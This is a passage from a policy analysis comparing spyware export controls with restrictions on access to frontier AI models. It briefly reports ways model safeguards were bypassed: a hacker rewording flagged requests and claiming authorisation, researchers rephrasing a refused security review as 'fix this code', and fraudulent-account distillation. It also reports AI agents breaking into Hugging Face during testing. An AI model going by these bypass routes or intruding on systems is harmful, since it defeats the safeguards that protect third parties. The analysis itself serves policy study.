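| 3 | $1.33 million | $1.52 million |
| 5 | $1.61 million | $2.01 million |

Even five resales at the higher rate only double the price. Markups on finished products can be large too. MATIC, which resold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau, charged nearly $1.5 million more than it had paid.

Roberts and Graham conclude that markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states and agencies. This reduces harm only to the extent that those buyers would have abused the tools. Poor police forces drop out first, whatever their record of abuse, while rich governments that routinely spy on dissidents pay the markup.

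Resale can also make the product worse. Buyers mostly want exploits for iPhones and Android phones, so brokers concentrate on those, and some sell the same exploit to several vendors. One patch can then disable several products. Old versions of spyware also keep circulating, and the more often people use them, the more likely researchers are to detect them. The chief executive of Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, said that a client had misused an outdated version of its product. The study treats this as evidence that vendors lose control once resellers are involved, although the customer was at fault in that example.

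#### Supervised vendors used them too

Intermediaries do badly on almost every measure. Few people know who owns them, they seldom see what the final user does, and a victim would struggle to identify them. But they worked for the supervised vendors rather than replacing them. Ten resellers helped NSO sell Pegasus to governments, and those in Mexico wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker. RCS Lab, an Italian company, was arranging sales of Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan by 2012, before the Wassenaar members controlled intrusion software. VASTech, a South African company, connected Hacking Team with local buyers.

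A licensed vendor's sale through a chain of resellers may be no easier to supervise than a sale by Intellexa. Estimating h₁ from the vendor's formal obligations, without considering how the spyware reached the customer, will make the old arrangement look safer than it was.

The study recommends that brokers and resellers bidding for American and British government contracts disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. This would help those two governments avoid bad suppliers, but it would not affect a reseller that deals only with Bangladesh or Turkmenistan.

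### Hackers for hire

Clients of a hack-for-hire firm name a target, and the firm's staff steal the target's messages. The clients never need to own or operate spyware, which opens the market to private clients, including people involved in lawsuits.

Appin, an Indian company, is the best-known example. A Reuters investigation described it as a "leading cyberespionage firm" that stole secrets from executives, politicians and military officers. In September 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Pat Harrigan asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put Appin on the Entity List with several related companies, including Sunkissed Organic Farms. Their letter, quoted by Techdirt, says Indian hacking groups have spied on Americans for more than fifteen years and targeted more than 1,000 lawyers at major American firms to influence lawsuits. It says there is evidence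 that the groups also worked at the request of Qatar's government. The Justice Department has indicted one of the hackers.

If the letter is accurate, these firms are less accountable than any spyware vendor. India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but a firm that hacks from India and sends its client stolen emails probably exports nothing on the control list. The firms accept private clients, while NSO and Hacking Team generally did not. They have also used the courts against the people who exposed them. Executives linked to one group persuaded an Indian court to order Reuters to take down its investigation worldwide, and Reuters restored it only after getting the order overturned.

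However, there is little reason to think that export controls sent them customers. The fifteen years before the letter go back to 2011, two years before the Wassenaar entry and ten years before the restrictions on NSO. The alleged work for Qatar comes closest to involving a government buyer, but no one has reported that a spyware vendor or licensing office had refused Qatar first. Many of the other clients could never have bought Pegasus, because NSO sells only to governments.

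Techdirt's Mike Masnick expects that a listing would raise Appin's costs, though American law firms could still work for it. Much of the damage to NSO from its listing came from lenders, employees and customers who did not want to be associated with it. A hacking firm that already works in secret under several names has fewer such relationships to lose.

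## Did the use of spyware fall overall?

No public figures show that spyware use has fallen since governments began to restrict it, but none measure use directly. Researchers instead track companies, software flaws, exploit prices and known targets, any of which can move in the opposite direction from the amount of spying. Together, these measures rule out a collapse of the spyware trade.

### The Atlantic Council's list of companies

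The Atlantic Council publishes the largest list of participants in the spyware trade. The first edition, by Roberts and colleagues, covered 435 "entities" in 42 countries up to the end of 2023. The second, from September 2025, covers 561 in 46 countries up to the end of 2024. Most of the increase comes from better searching and from entities that do not make spyware. Panagiotopoulos cites the total of more than 500 in an article that says spyware proliferation has "skyrocketed".

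The researchers added 130 entities: 55 individuals, 34 investors, 18 business partners, 10 suppliers, 7 subsidiaries, 4 vendors and 2 holding companies. Of these, 87 were already active before 2024 but missing from the first edition. These 87 include companies that resold Pegasus in Mexico and had been in business since at least 2011.

The other 43 date from 2024, but they are probably not all new companies. The researchers describe all 20 American investors they added as "established in 2024". But one of the newcomers they highlight, AE Industrial Partners, is an older investment firm that bought into Paragon late that year. "Established" therefore seems to mean that an entity entered the spyware business in 2024. The rise in American investors, from 11 to 31, must be partly real, but an investor that buys an existing vendor does not by itself add spyware to the market.

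The total also cannot show a decline, because it includes every entity the researchers have found in the trade since 1992. When QuaDream closed, the total stayed the same. A count of the entities active in each year would be more useful, but the researchers assumed that a company was still active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed, so the count would still include any vendor that had quietly stopped selling.

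The list can also miss growth. Roberts and colleagues started with the vendors that Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, Carnegie and the press had exposed most, then searched company registries for their partners and owners. Registries in Britain and Czechia are good, but those in Israel, India, Mexico and the UAE reveal little or nothing. If a restriction pushed a vendor from Prague to Dubai, the researchers might lose track of it, and the market would appear to shrink when the vendor had only moved.

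### SIPRI's map of spyware makers

Bromley and Maletta mapped the companies making surveillance tools in August 2025 and found 43 that make spyware, in 18 states. Twenty-five of the companies (58 per cent) are in India, Israel and Italy. The table sorts all 43 by whether their home state applies the Wassenaar control list.

| Status of the home state | States | Spyware makers |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar member | Australia, Austria, Czechia, Germany, India, Italy, Luxembourg, Russia, Spain, Turkey, UK, US | 25 |
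| Applies the list without being a member | Cyprus, Israel, North Macedonia, Singapore, UAE | 16 |
| Neither | China | 2 |

Two of the 43 makers, or about 5 per cent, are outside the system, but the true share is probably higher because SIPRI had more information about companies in Europe and North America than about those in China and Russia. The count may therefore understate how many other sellers refused buyers could turn to. Ten undiscovered Chinese makers would raise the share to 12 in 53, or 23 per cent, though they would help refused buyers only if they sold abroad.

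A state that applies the list does not have to refuse any exports. A stricter test is whether the state has promised to use export controls to prevent human rights abuses, either as an EU member or by endorsing one of three international texts on surveillance exports. Twenty of the 43 spyware makers (47 per cent) are in such states, compared with 68 per cent of all makers of surveillance tools. Of the other 23, 11 are in Israel, five in India, two each in China and the UAE, and one each in Russia, Singapore and Turkey.

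Whether a government made the promise is a poor guide to what its officials do. Greece made it but licensed Predator for Madagascar, while Israel did not make it but blocked sales to Morocco. A refused ministry needs only one willing vendor with a working product, so displacement could happen even if few makers are unsupervised. The map also gives a vendor with 30 staff the same weight as one with 700, and it covers a single month, so it cannot show whether the industry is growing.

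### Zero-days used in attacks

Each year, Google's analysts count the zero-days they know attackers have used. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Many have little to do with spyware, since 43 of the 90 in 2025 were in business software and network equipment. In phone operating systems, which matter most to spyware vendors, the analysts counted 17 in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

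In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to state hacking groups. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google traced 42 of the 90 to a user, including 18 definitely or probably to vendors. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* gives the firm attributions as 15 for vendors and 12 for states. That lead of three is small compared with the 48 zero-days that Google did not trace.

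Vendors had already drawn level with states in the 2024 edition of Google's review, which attributed half of the exploits linked to governments to vendors, according to Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time*. Their later share, 15 out of 27, is 56 per cent. If two of those 15 had been a state's own work, states would still have been ahead, by 14 to 13.

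The number of flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks, since the WhatsApp flaw behind the 2019 Pegasus attack would count the same as a flaw used once against one minister. Better defences can also raise the count by making attackers chain more flaws together. Charrier and colleagues note that several exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws, and that researchers recovered more complete chains than before. If the average phone chain grew from two flaws in 2023 to three in 2025 (invented averages), the 17 flaws of 2023 would make eight or nine chains, and the 15 of 2025 would make five.

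Google's analysts may be right that vendors now reach more customers, but the exploit count doesn't measure customers. A vendor whose exploits stop working sooner needs more of them to serve the same customers, as Intellexa did in 2023 when Chrome's updates kept blocking its exploits.

Changes in detection also affect the count. Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, counted 81 zero-days in 2021, and its lower figure for 2022 was still almost double that for 2020. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Proliferation of Zero-days* reported that none of its interviewees believed attacks had more than doubled in so short a time, and that they thought defenders were catching more of them. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, likewise describes Google's earlier series as covering only zero-days that were detected and disclosed.

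Attackers can also get better at hiding. Browser flaws fell to less than 10 per cent of the total in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues attribute to both stronger browsers and more careful attackers. Google also revises old totals. It first put the 2024 figure at 75, as ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* shows.

Detected uses of spyware rose by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but actual use still fell if the chance of detecting each use rose by more than 15 per cent. Nobody knows that chance for any year.

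### Exploit prices

Advertised prices for exploits have risen, as one might expect if the restrictions made exploits scarcer. The broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for phone exploits in 2018, according to Red Hot Cyber. By 2024 it was offering between $5 million and $7 million for ways to break into iPhones, according to 9to5Mac.

But export controls may not have caused the rise. Phones became harder to break into over the same years, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that prices rise when a target gets harder. It also notes that prices can fall when sellers offer too many exploits of one kind. Such a glut developed in 2019. Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* quoted an executive of the broker Zerodium as saying it had begun to refuse some iPhone exploits.

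Export controls could raise or lower the price of exploits. Rules that discourage researchers from selling across borders would reduce supply and raise the price, while rules that stop vendors from selling to dozens of governments would leave the vendors with less money for exploits and lower it. A flat price could mean that both had happened.

Advertised prices also differ from what buyers pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that separates offers from sales, includes purchases from Hacking Team's leaked files. The company paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit that a broker had priced at $150,000, and $80,500 for another priced at $100,000. Tech Monitor reports that payments to researchers revealed by leaks came in stages, and that the buyer could cancel them if someone else used the exploit.

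In the compilation's most striking case, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain but paid a former manager at an American defence contractor $1.3 million for eight stolen exploits, or about $160,000 each. This probably exaggerates the gap between advertised and paid prices, because a single exploit is worth far less than a complete chain. Advertised prices can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive said that rivals were probably offering more than their outdated public price lists showed, according to SecurityWeek.

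The price ministries pay for finished spyware would be a better measure of how hard it is to get. On a leaked NSO price list from 2016, installation and 110 phones come to $1.95 million. Intellexa later asked €8 million for up to 100 infections, about four times as much. This may not reflect a rise in prices, because Saudi Arabia reportedly paid NSO $55 million in 2017, which suggests the list is a poor guide to what NSO's customers paid.

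### Known targets and warnings

Counts of people targeted with spyware come closest to measuring harm, but no yearly series exists. WhatsApp's figures are about 1,400 targets of NSO's Pegasus in 2019, about 90 of Paragon's spyware in 2025, and fewer than ten of NSO's links in early 2026. These figures don't establish that spyware use fell overall, because they cover two different vendors and only attacks through WhatsApp. NSO also had a strong reason to use other routes after a court barred it from targeting WhatsApp.

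Apple's warnings cover attacks by many vendors, but Apple does not say how many people it warns each time. It began sending them in November 2021, the month the United States blacklisted NSO. Because some recipients then went to researchers, known infections would probably have risen after the listing even if the number of attacks had not changed.

Investigators also look where they expect abuse. A journalist with a contact at Citizen Lab is much more likely to learn of an infection than a local official in a country with no digital rights group.

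### What the trend would have been without controls

Even a reliable yearly count would not show what the restrictions did, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Suppose spyware use grew by 20 per cent over some period but would have grown by 50 per cent without the restrictions. The restrictions would then have cut use by a fifth, even though it rose. Some growth was likely in any case, given the spread of encrypted messaging.

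There is hardly any data on spyware for the years before the Wassenaar entry, which members adopted in December 2013. Google's list of zero-days begins at about that time, and Carnegie's inventory of purchases begins only in 2011. The Atlantic Council's list goes back to 1992, but its early years had to be reconstructed from company records and later leaks.

The later restrictions have a better baseline, but they came too close together for yearly totals to show the effect of each. The American listing of NSO and Israel's cut were only weeks apart, and three more American measures followed by September 2024. A new iPhone could also have changed the totals.

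Artificial intelligence will make the figures even harder to interpret. A 2026 Atlantic Council article predicts that AI will make zero-days much cheaper and quicker for spyware vendors to find. *Demystifying the Mythos* points out that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in bulk. Zero-day prices and counts could therefore change sharply from 2026 onwards, regardless of export licensing decisions.

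### A comparison that could answer the question

A better test would compare governments that were refused spyware with similar governments that were not, before and after the refusals. It would measure whether each government had working spyware from any vendor.

Suppose that half of the refused governments and half of the others had spyware at the start, and that five years later 60 per cent of the refused governments and 75 per cent of the others have it. The refused group gained 10 percentage points and the other group gained 25, so the estimated effect of refusal is a reduction of 15 points. A before-and-after comparison of the refused governments alone would suggest that the restrictions failed, because their use rose. If the refused governments also signed with new vendors faster than the others did, that would be evidence of displacement. Many of Predator's customers might have bought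 it anyway, and purchases by the other governments would give a rough estimate of how many.

The same approach could separate the American listing from Israel's cut, because they affected different customers.

| | Country stayed on Israel's list | Country left off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor on the Entity List | NSO's customers in most EU states | Morocco, with NSO |
| Vendor not on the Entity List | Italy, with Paragon | Ghana, with QuaDream |

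Comparing the rows would show the effect of the listing, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the cut, but each cell currently has too few known customers to estimate either effect.

The groups would also have to be similar, which is difficult because officials are supposed to refuse the worst buyers. Israel's list allows one fairly close comparison, because it left out Hungary and Poland but kept their EU neighbours Czechia, Slovakia and Romania. But two countries are a very small sample, Poland's government changed in 2023, and vendors elsewhere in the EU could sell to both countries without a licence.

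Governments already hold much of the missing information. Wassenaar members tell one another when they refuse dual-use exports to non-members, and EU states share both approvals and refusals. Little of this is public. The EU's published figures, for example, do not name buyers. A US law from August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on licence applications, but only aggregate statistics will be public.

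Governments can publish more. Swiss figures are detailed enough to identify spyware licences, both granted and denied, and Britain publishes similar detail on the licences it grants. Bromley and Maletta want states to agree on minimum standards for such data. For the comparison described here, each entry would need the date, product, destination, type of agency and decision. Israel would also have to publish its approved list from before the cut. Publishing all this a few years late would protect most commercial secrets and still allow the comparison.

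Researchers would still need to know which governments had spyware. Citizen Lab and Recorded Future already trace vendors' servers to particular countries, and Apple and WhatsApp could add the number of people they warn in each country each year. Researchers would have to search equally hard in both groups, because a more thorough search in the countries that had been refused would find more infections there and make the refusals look less effective than they were.

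## What this implies for restricting access to frontier AI models

AI developers and governments restrict access to frontier models, the most capable AI models, partly because these models can find and exploit software flaws. Some of these restrictions closely resemble the controls on spyware. But a ministry that could not buy Pegasus had to find another vendor, whereas someone refused a frontier model can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. The best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the frontier. Refusal therefore delays access to a given capability by months, and the benefit of this delay depends largely on whether defenders use it to fix flaws.

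### Who can use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted these organisations to fix their software first.

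OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, gave more people access to its cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a tiered programme in which users who pass stricter identity checks get more powerful tools. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for code that exploits a known flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers to help detect the flaw instead, while the version for vetted users writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

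OpenAI later moved to restrict access, while Anthropic widened it. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber abilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into a security product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it launched an expanded three-tier scheme that security teams can apply to join.

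Anthropic also refuses customers because of who owns them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from China and other barred places had kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Anthropic therefore barred any business more than 50 per cent owned by companies in those places, wherever the business operates. OpenAI and Google pay more attention to where a customer is. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), the Financial Times found that both had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as US law allows.

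The US government has mostly restricted chips and particular companies. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, the parameters of a trained model, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Also in January 2025, the government added Z.ai, a Beijing developer of open-weight models, to the Entity List, which cut the company off from Nvidia's advanced chips.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier, is a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

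Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that officials imposed the controls after hearing of a way round the safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it saw found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June, a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement for all the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

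The order rested on a new reading of the law, which treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not count remote use of software as an export. Spyware vendors benefit from this gap when customers run the product on the vendor's servers. The order would have closed the gap, at least for AI. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

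The newest American control, in force since 19 November 2026, will stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese.

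| Restriction on AI | What decides who gets in | Closest spyware control |
|---|---|---|
| Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI | Identity and purpose, which the developer checks | A vendor's vetting of its customers |
| Bans on users in China | Location | Israel's list of approved buyer countries |
| Anthropic's ownership rule and the November chip rule | The customer's owners | Checks on the final user behind a reseller |
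| The June 2026 order | Nationality, with exemptions for trusted partners | Export licences |
| Listing of Z.ai | Nobody, since it restricts the developer's suppliers | Listing of NSO Group |

### Who says the limits help Chinese models

In June, in the first days of the order, several people predicted that it would send customers to Chinese open-weight models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quoted Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint saying it would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected governments and companies to look at French and Canadian developers as well as Chinese ones. Z.ai, which was selling an alternative, told customers that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules".

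Others argue that restricting models cannot work for long. In the cybersecurity newsletter article *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to spend their effort on defence. A Lawfare article suggests that years of denying chips to China may have sped up Chinese developers. Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5 models entirely on Chinese chips from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

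Supporters of restriction rarely deny that open models will catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Two contributors to this debate draw different lessons from the spyware controls. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text on intrusion software, argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that broad rules hurt defenders. The Atlantic Council article argues that rules tied to countries and company names are easy to get round, but it explicitly opposes abandoning controls. Neither uses the spyware cases to argue that refused customers ended up with worse sellers, the claim Israeli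 executives made most often.

### How far behind the free models are

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a level of ability and the open-weight model matching it. Customers can use a closed model only through servers run by its developer or approved partners. Estimates of the lag vary with the date and the ability tested.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
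|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A combined score from many tests | About 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 93 days |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The September figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the research group's two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

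For restrictions aimed at hacking, the relevant lag behind closed models is four to seven months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June model, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. That attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed in its tests.

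AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's large jump. If open models trailed Mythos Preview by the six to seven months that Epoch AI reported, an equivalent was due in October or November 2026, about when Anthropic widened its own access tiers.

### Did refused users switch?

Figures from the June order come closest to a test. Developers use the service OpenRouter to send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), published on a personal website, calculated each company's weekly share of the text that users sent through OpenRouter.

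| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |

The table does not establish the analysis's conclusion that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and a cheap new model attracts users whether or not a rival has disappeared. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order did not affect, lost more share than Anthropic. Anthropic's starting share of 20.7 per cent includes the days of Fable's launch. Measured from the week before, when its share was 19.1 per cent, it lost only 1.5 points. The analysis's daily figures for an older Z.ai model imply that Z.ai started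 with a little over 1 per cent, not zero.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they use a service built for switching between models. Their shift to Chinese models came long before the order. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Gordon found that the four most popular models in the week of the order were all Chinese. Price explains much of this. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5.

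Some customers probably went to another supervised developer. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools, wrote in July that OpenAI was winning users because nobody knew whether Fable would remain available. An American customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI was still subject to American law and to a developer's safeguards. This is roughly what happened when Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought from Paragon rather than NSO.

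These figures describe ordinary customers. Evidence about malicious ones is thinner, and the best-documented case involves no switching. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged ten requests in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past these flags by rewording the requests and saying that the work was authorised. A hacker whom closed models rarely refuse has little reason to look for an open one, although Uren thinks a free model could now do the same job.

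Companies that Anthropic had barred seem to have put more effort into evasion than into finding a substitute. Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to train its own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is accurate, Alibaba went to great trouble to use Claude even though it had good models of its own. RTÉ reported that some people in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. It also linked the absence of ChatGPT to the growth of Chinese models, a kind of displacement on the scale of a national industry.

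### What the two cases share

Resellers and foreign subsidiaries have weakened controls on both spyware and frontier AI. A Chinese company can buy through a Singapore subsidiary, much as Bangladesh got surveillance equipment through a Swiss company, because the supplier's paperwork names an acceptable customer. The Atlantic Council article's main example is QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that it says set up abroad to reach Europe after export controls restricted it. That account fits the record poorly, because QuaDream's Cypriot arrangement seems to have been a way around Israel's own licensing. But the general point about subsidiaries holds, and Anthropic reached it independently when it changed its rules in 2025.

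Spyware controls and restrictions on AI access are also both vulnerable to false declarations. Hacking Team's customers signed promises about how they would use the product, and the hacker in Addis Ababa typed one into a chat window. Checking identity helps, because a named penetration tester could lose their job and reputation. But if Anthropic is right about the 25,000 accounts, they got past an automated check on a scale that no spyware buyer needed.

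Broad rules hurt defenders in both cases. Anthropic privately showed Moussouris the paper behind the June order, and she is apparently the only outside expert to have read it. She writes that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that test whether a fix works. Defenders need that ability. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter saying Anthropic's models were good at this work but "not uniquely good".

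The Wassenaar members had an easier problem than AI developers do when they exempted defensive exchanges of know-how, because an official can usually tell such an exchange from the sale of a surveillance system. A request to fix code looks the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it. Exempting such requests would therefore help attackers as much as defenders, so AI developers have to base access on who is asking.

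### Where the analogy breaks down

Spyware vendors sell almost exclusively to governments, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product for hundreds of millions of people. Licensing offices that handle a few spyware applications a year could not examine each user of a chatbot. Just Security notes that export law is designed for separate transfers between known parties, while a model gives anonymous users unlimited answers on demand. The developer must therefore do most of the checking, and governments can supervise the developer more easily than its users.

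Developers of closed models also see much more of their customers' activity than most spyware vendors admit to seeing, because the models run on servers that the developers or their partners control. Anthropic kept Fable's customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and it can cut off an account at once. NSO could also disconnect customers, but it rarely did, and each disconnection cost it millions. Closing one account among hundreds of millions costs a developer almost nothing, but it is hard to identify which account to close, as the ten flagged requests from Addis Ababa show.

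A developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. A user who switches from a closed model to GLM-5.2 escapes all supervision. Intellexa's customers never fully did, because Intellexa could stop sending them new exploits.

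Spyware needs a steady supply of new exploits, but downloaded weights keep working indefinitely. They lose value much more slowly than spyware does, and only as better models help defenders fix the flaws that an old model can find.

GLM-5.2 is free, but it has about 744 billion parameters and needs a cluster of expensive processors, so most people would pay Z.ai or another company to run it. These companies could monitor users, but anyone they refused could go to another host or rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, compared with $85 for the closed models they resembled. These amounts are tiny next to the millions that spyware vendors charge.

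An open model, however, is not spyware and comes without a ready-made implant or a zero-click chain for an iPhone. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for about $1,000 each. A ministry that has been refused access but has a few competent programmers could now do part of a vendor's work itself.

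### A worked case with delay

In the earlier formula, harm rose only if the replacement share d exceeded h₁/h₂, with replacements available at once. To add a delay, let h₁ and h₂ be harm per month, T the number of months considered, and m the number of months before a substitute arrives. The change in harm is then

S × (d × h₂ × (T − m) − h₁ × T)

and harm rises only if d is greater than (h₁/h₂) × T/(T − m).

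In an invented example, a developer refuses access to 100 people who would each have done one unit of harm a month for two years, after allowing for the chance that the developer would have caught them. Had it given them access, total harm would have been 2,400 units. A free model of equal ability appears after m months. Those who switch to it each do 1.5 units of harm a month, because nobody monitors them, and the rest do no harm.

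| Delay before the free model | Share that must switch for harm to rise | Harm if half switch | Harm if all switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 3 months | 76% | 1,575 | 3,150 |
| 6 months | 89% | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| 8 months | 100% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 12 months | Harm cannot rise | 900 | 1,800 |

With a six-month delay, refusal backfires only if nearly nine in ten refused buyers switch. That is quite possible when the substitute is free and needs no contract, but far less plausible for ministries that must negotiate with a new vendor. The delay matters less over a longer period, so over five years refusal backfires if more than 74 per cent switch.

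The table makes refusal look somewhat worse than it is, because the free model appears whether or not the developer refuses anyone. Some of the 100 people would have moved to it anyway because nobody monitors its use. The table also covers only one model. If a developer refuses the same people access to each new model, they stay about six months behind for as long as free models lag by that much.

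The table may also overstate the benefit of refusal, because it counts six months without attacks as harm avoided for good. That is right for harm that attackers do at a steady rate, such as spying. But if attackers are working through a stock of existing flaws, refusal prevents only the attacks whose flaws somebody fixes in the meantime and postpones the rest.

Suppose there are 1,000 such flaws and defenders with early access fix 100 a month. The free model's users would have 400 left to find if it arrived after six months, or 700 if it arrived after three. If the restriction also cuts off defenders, as the June order did, all 1,000 remain. Without any restriction, attackers and defenders would start on all 1,000 at the same time.

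Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws its models find, rather than finding them. An attacker with an open model can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, as in Epoch AI's Firefox result. The months gained by refusing access therefore help little unless updates also reach users quickly.

### Which restrictions the spyware record supports

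The record most firmly supports rules that protect defenders' access from the start. The Wassenaar entry and the June order were both so broad that they restricted defenders too. Access tiers avoid most of this problem if small security firms and unpaid maintainers of free software can qualify as easily as Apple or Microsoft.

Israel's list of approved countries is evidence against using a customer's location as the main test. Israel approved Greece, Italy and Spain, where targets of government spyware have since sought redress, and some governments it left out kept their Israeli spyware for years. An ownership test like Anthropic's or the November chip rule's is better, but it will fail wherever resellers hide their customers. The Atlantic Council article recommends that AI resellers and business customers disclose their owners, and that officials track the people behind restricted companies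 as well as the company names. Those recommendations fit what happened with Intellexa, though nobody has shown that disclosure stopped a spyware sale.

The controls apply to one company, and Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. When the United States listed NSO, its competitor QuaDream stood to gain customers, and only Israel's separate cut prevented it. A rule covering every model above a given level of ability would give users less reason to change developers. The evidence for this is moderate, because few NSO customers are known to have moved.

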